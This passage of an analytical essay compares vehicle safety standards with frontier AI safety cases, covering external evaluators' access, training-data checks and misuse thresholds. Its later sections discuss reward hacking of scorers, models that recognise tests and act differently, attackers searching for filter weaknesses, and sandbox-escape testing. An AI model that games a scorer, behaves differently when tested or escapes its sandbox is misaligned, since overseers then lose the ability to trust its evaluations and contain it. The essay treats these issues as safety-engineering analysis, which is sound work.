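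A long checklist can also encourage paper safety if staff fill it in after making the decision. Feakins and colleagues raise a related objection to turning safety case arguments into rigid standards, because safety cases have to fit the particular system. Prompts partly avoid this rigidity because a company can argue that a given prompt does not apply.

### Independent assessment

Frontier developers have done more on independent assessment than on the other practices they could borrow. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and documentation, and can talk to the staff responsible. This is much more access than an independent audit under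 UL 4600 requires. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

The terms of publication are the weaker part of these external evaluations. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The reviewers could not independently disclose what was redacted, although they expect more openness in future. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes. UL 4600, however, does not require publication.

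Outside assessors also usually examine different things in frontier AI and under UL 4600. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. A UL 4600 assessor compares a whole argument with a published list of criteria. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case is closer to a UL 4600 assessment, and it was possible only because Google had published the case. An assessor's report on a component safety case would help customers most if it listed the version, criteria and conditions, even if the evidence stayed private.

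### Where the standards assume too much

ISO/PAS 8800 fits a company that controls its training data and knows the task its model will perform, such as detecting stop signs. A frontier developer controls the data but doesn't train its model for a single task, and the integrator who puts that model in a vehicle knows the task but doesn't control the pretraining data.

Even a developer that holds its training data would find them hard to check. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words. Software can search such a collection for known problems, but ISO/PAS 8800 also expects a company to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement, and a general-purpose model has no specific task, such as recognizing stop signs, from which to derive one. A developer could instead start with abilities it does not want the model to acquire,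 as in the weapons example, and specify which material to filter out.

The standard's emphasis on supervised learning also fits frontier training poorly, because reinforcement learning uses a scoring method in place of labels. A model that finds a way to score well without doing the task has still met its specification, so a standard for frontier training would need requirements for the scoring method as well as the data. For example, it could require developers to look for ways to cheat each scorer before a long training run.

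Feakins and colleagues ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage or a certain number of deaths. The definitions they take from general safety engineering suggest that the harm need not be so large, because a hazard is any potential source of harm, and engineers consider the size of the harm when they estimate the risk. A developer would therefore log a scorer that rewards cheating as a hazard from the start, even if the first consequences were trivial. Frontier policies that begin at catastrophic harm may miss this early stage.

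The division of knowledge also suggests how the next standards could divide duties. The provider would be responsible for the data, the scoring method and the version, and the integrator for the use. That can work only if a claim about a model is meaningful before anyone knows how the model will be used.

### Can a model be safe without a context?

Many safety engineers would say that a developer cannot make a safety case for a model apart from its use. UL 4600 defines safety through the risk of a whole item, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* relies on the same tradition, in which a safety case concerns a system in a given context. McDermid and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of analysing a part outside its context with an electric motor. Its manufacturer can foresee that the motor may stop, but only someone who knows the product can tell whether stopping is harmless, as in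 a desk fan, or dangerous, as in power steering. The problem is harder for a language model because the list of products that could use it is open-ended.

The usual reply is that conditions of use supply the missing context, as the safety manual does for an operating system. Some writers on frontier AI already define a system's safety relative to how it will be used. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an argument that a system is safe enough "to deploy in a given way", such as releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain tasks.

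How well this reply works depends on whether anyone can check the conditions. An integrator can check whether a processor has a memory protection unit, but not whether its customers' requests will resemble those in the provider's tests. Conditions about access are more like the processor example, because ordinary software can enforce which tools the model may use, which files it can read and which actions need a person's approval. A component claim that depends mainly on access conditions is therefore plausible, while one that depends on what people will type is weak, however precise the number.

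Conditions can also be so strict that the claim helps few customers. A provider could make a strong claim about an agent that can't access the network or change files, but most companies buy agents to do both.

A stronger reply would be to show that the model cannot cause the harm in any setting, so that the claim needs no conditions. Barrett and colleagues would welcome such an argument, but after the Hugging Face incident they doubt that one will remain possible for the most capable models. An argument that the model is aligned, and so would not cause harm in any setting, would also work, but they know of none.

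In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because dividing the argument hides how development steps affect one another, but they accept that safety cases contain analyses of components as well as of the whole system. Component safety cases are compatible with this advice if each one covers the model's whole development and the integrator still writes the case for the product. The provider's document should then avoid the word "safe" and state how often the model fails, in what ways and under which conditions.

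### Misuse and loss of control

The calculations that vehicle engineers rely on do not work for misuse. ISO 26262 rates how often a car is in a dangerous situation, and a test on a representative mix of situations predicts how often the car will fail. This works for hazards such as bad weather, which occur regardless of where a detector is weakest, but attackers search for its weaknesses. The two filters discussed earlier together miss about 1 harmful exchange in 1,700, so someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 45% chance of getting through. Even if the filters failed independently and together missed only 1 in 10,000, the chance would be nearly 10%. Once an attacker has found wording that works, anyone can copy it.

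Frontier developers base decisions about misuse on what a model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with suitable tools can discover new vulnerabilities in many hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human help. The threshold does not depend on how often anyone will attempt such attacks. An ASIL combines severity with exposure and controllability, and nobody has a sound estimate of exposure or controllability for an attack that has not happened yet. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, such as letting go of the wheel, but those drivers are not trying to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would.

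Loss of control undermines test evidence because a capable model might learn to recognise tests, and behave differently in them, without anyone intending it. A braking controller behaves the same way on a test bench and on the road unless somebody has programmed it not to. Volkswagen's engineers did program diesel software to recognise emissions tests, and US regulators exposed it in 2015. The formulas for counting failure-free hours or encounters assume that being tested does not change the system's behaviour. More hours would not make that assumption true, so developers also need ways to detect whether a model is treating a situation as a test.

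Deciding which risks to accept is also difficult. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest the British principle that a company must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But if the harm counts as infinite, no finite effort is disproportionate, and the principle would permanently forbid deployment. Using the principle therefore requires putting a finite value on the catastrophe, and the vehicle standards give no basis for choosing one.

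The practice that carries over best is restricting where the system may operate, as a car maker does when it excludes driving in snow. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. A car maker can treat the snow restriction as settled once the car reliably recognises snow, but OpenAI's restriction has to hold against the model itself. A test in which no model escapes shows only that those models did not find a way out, so OpenAI has to repeat it with every more capable model.
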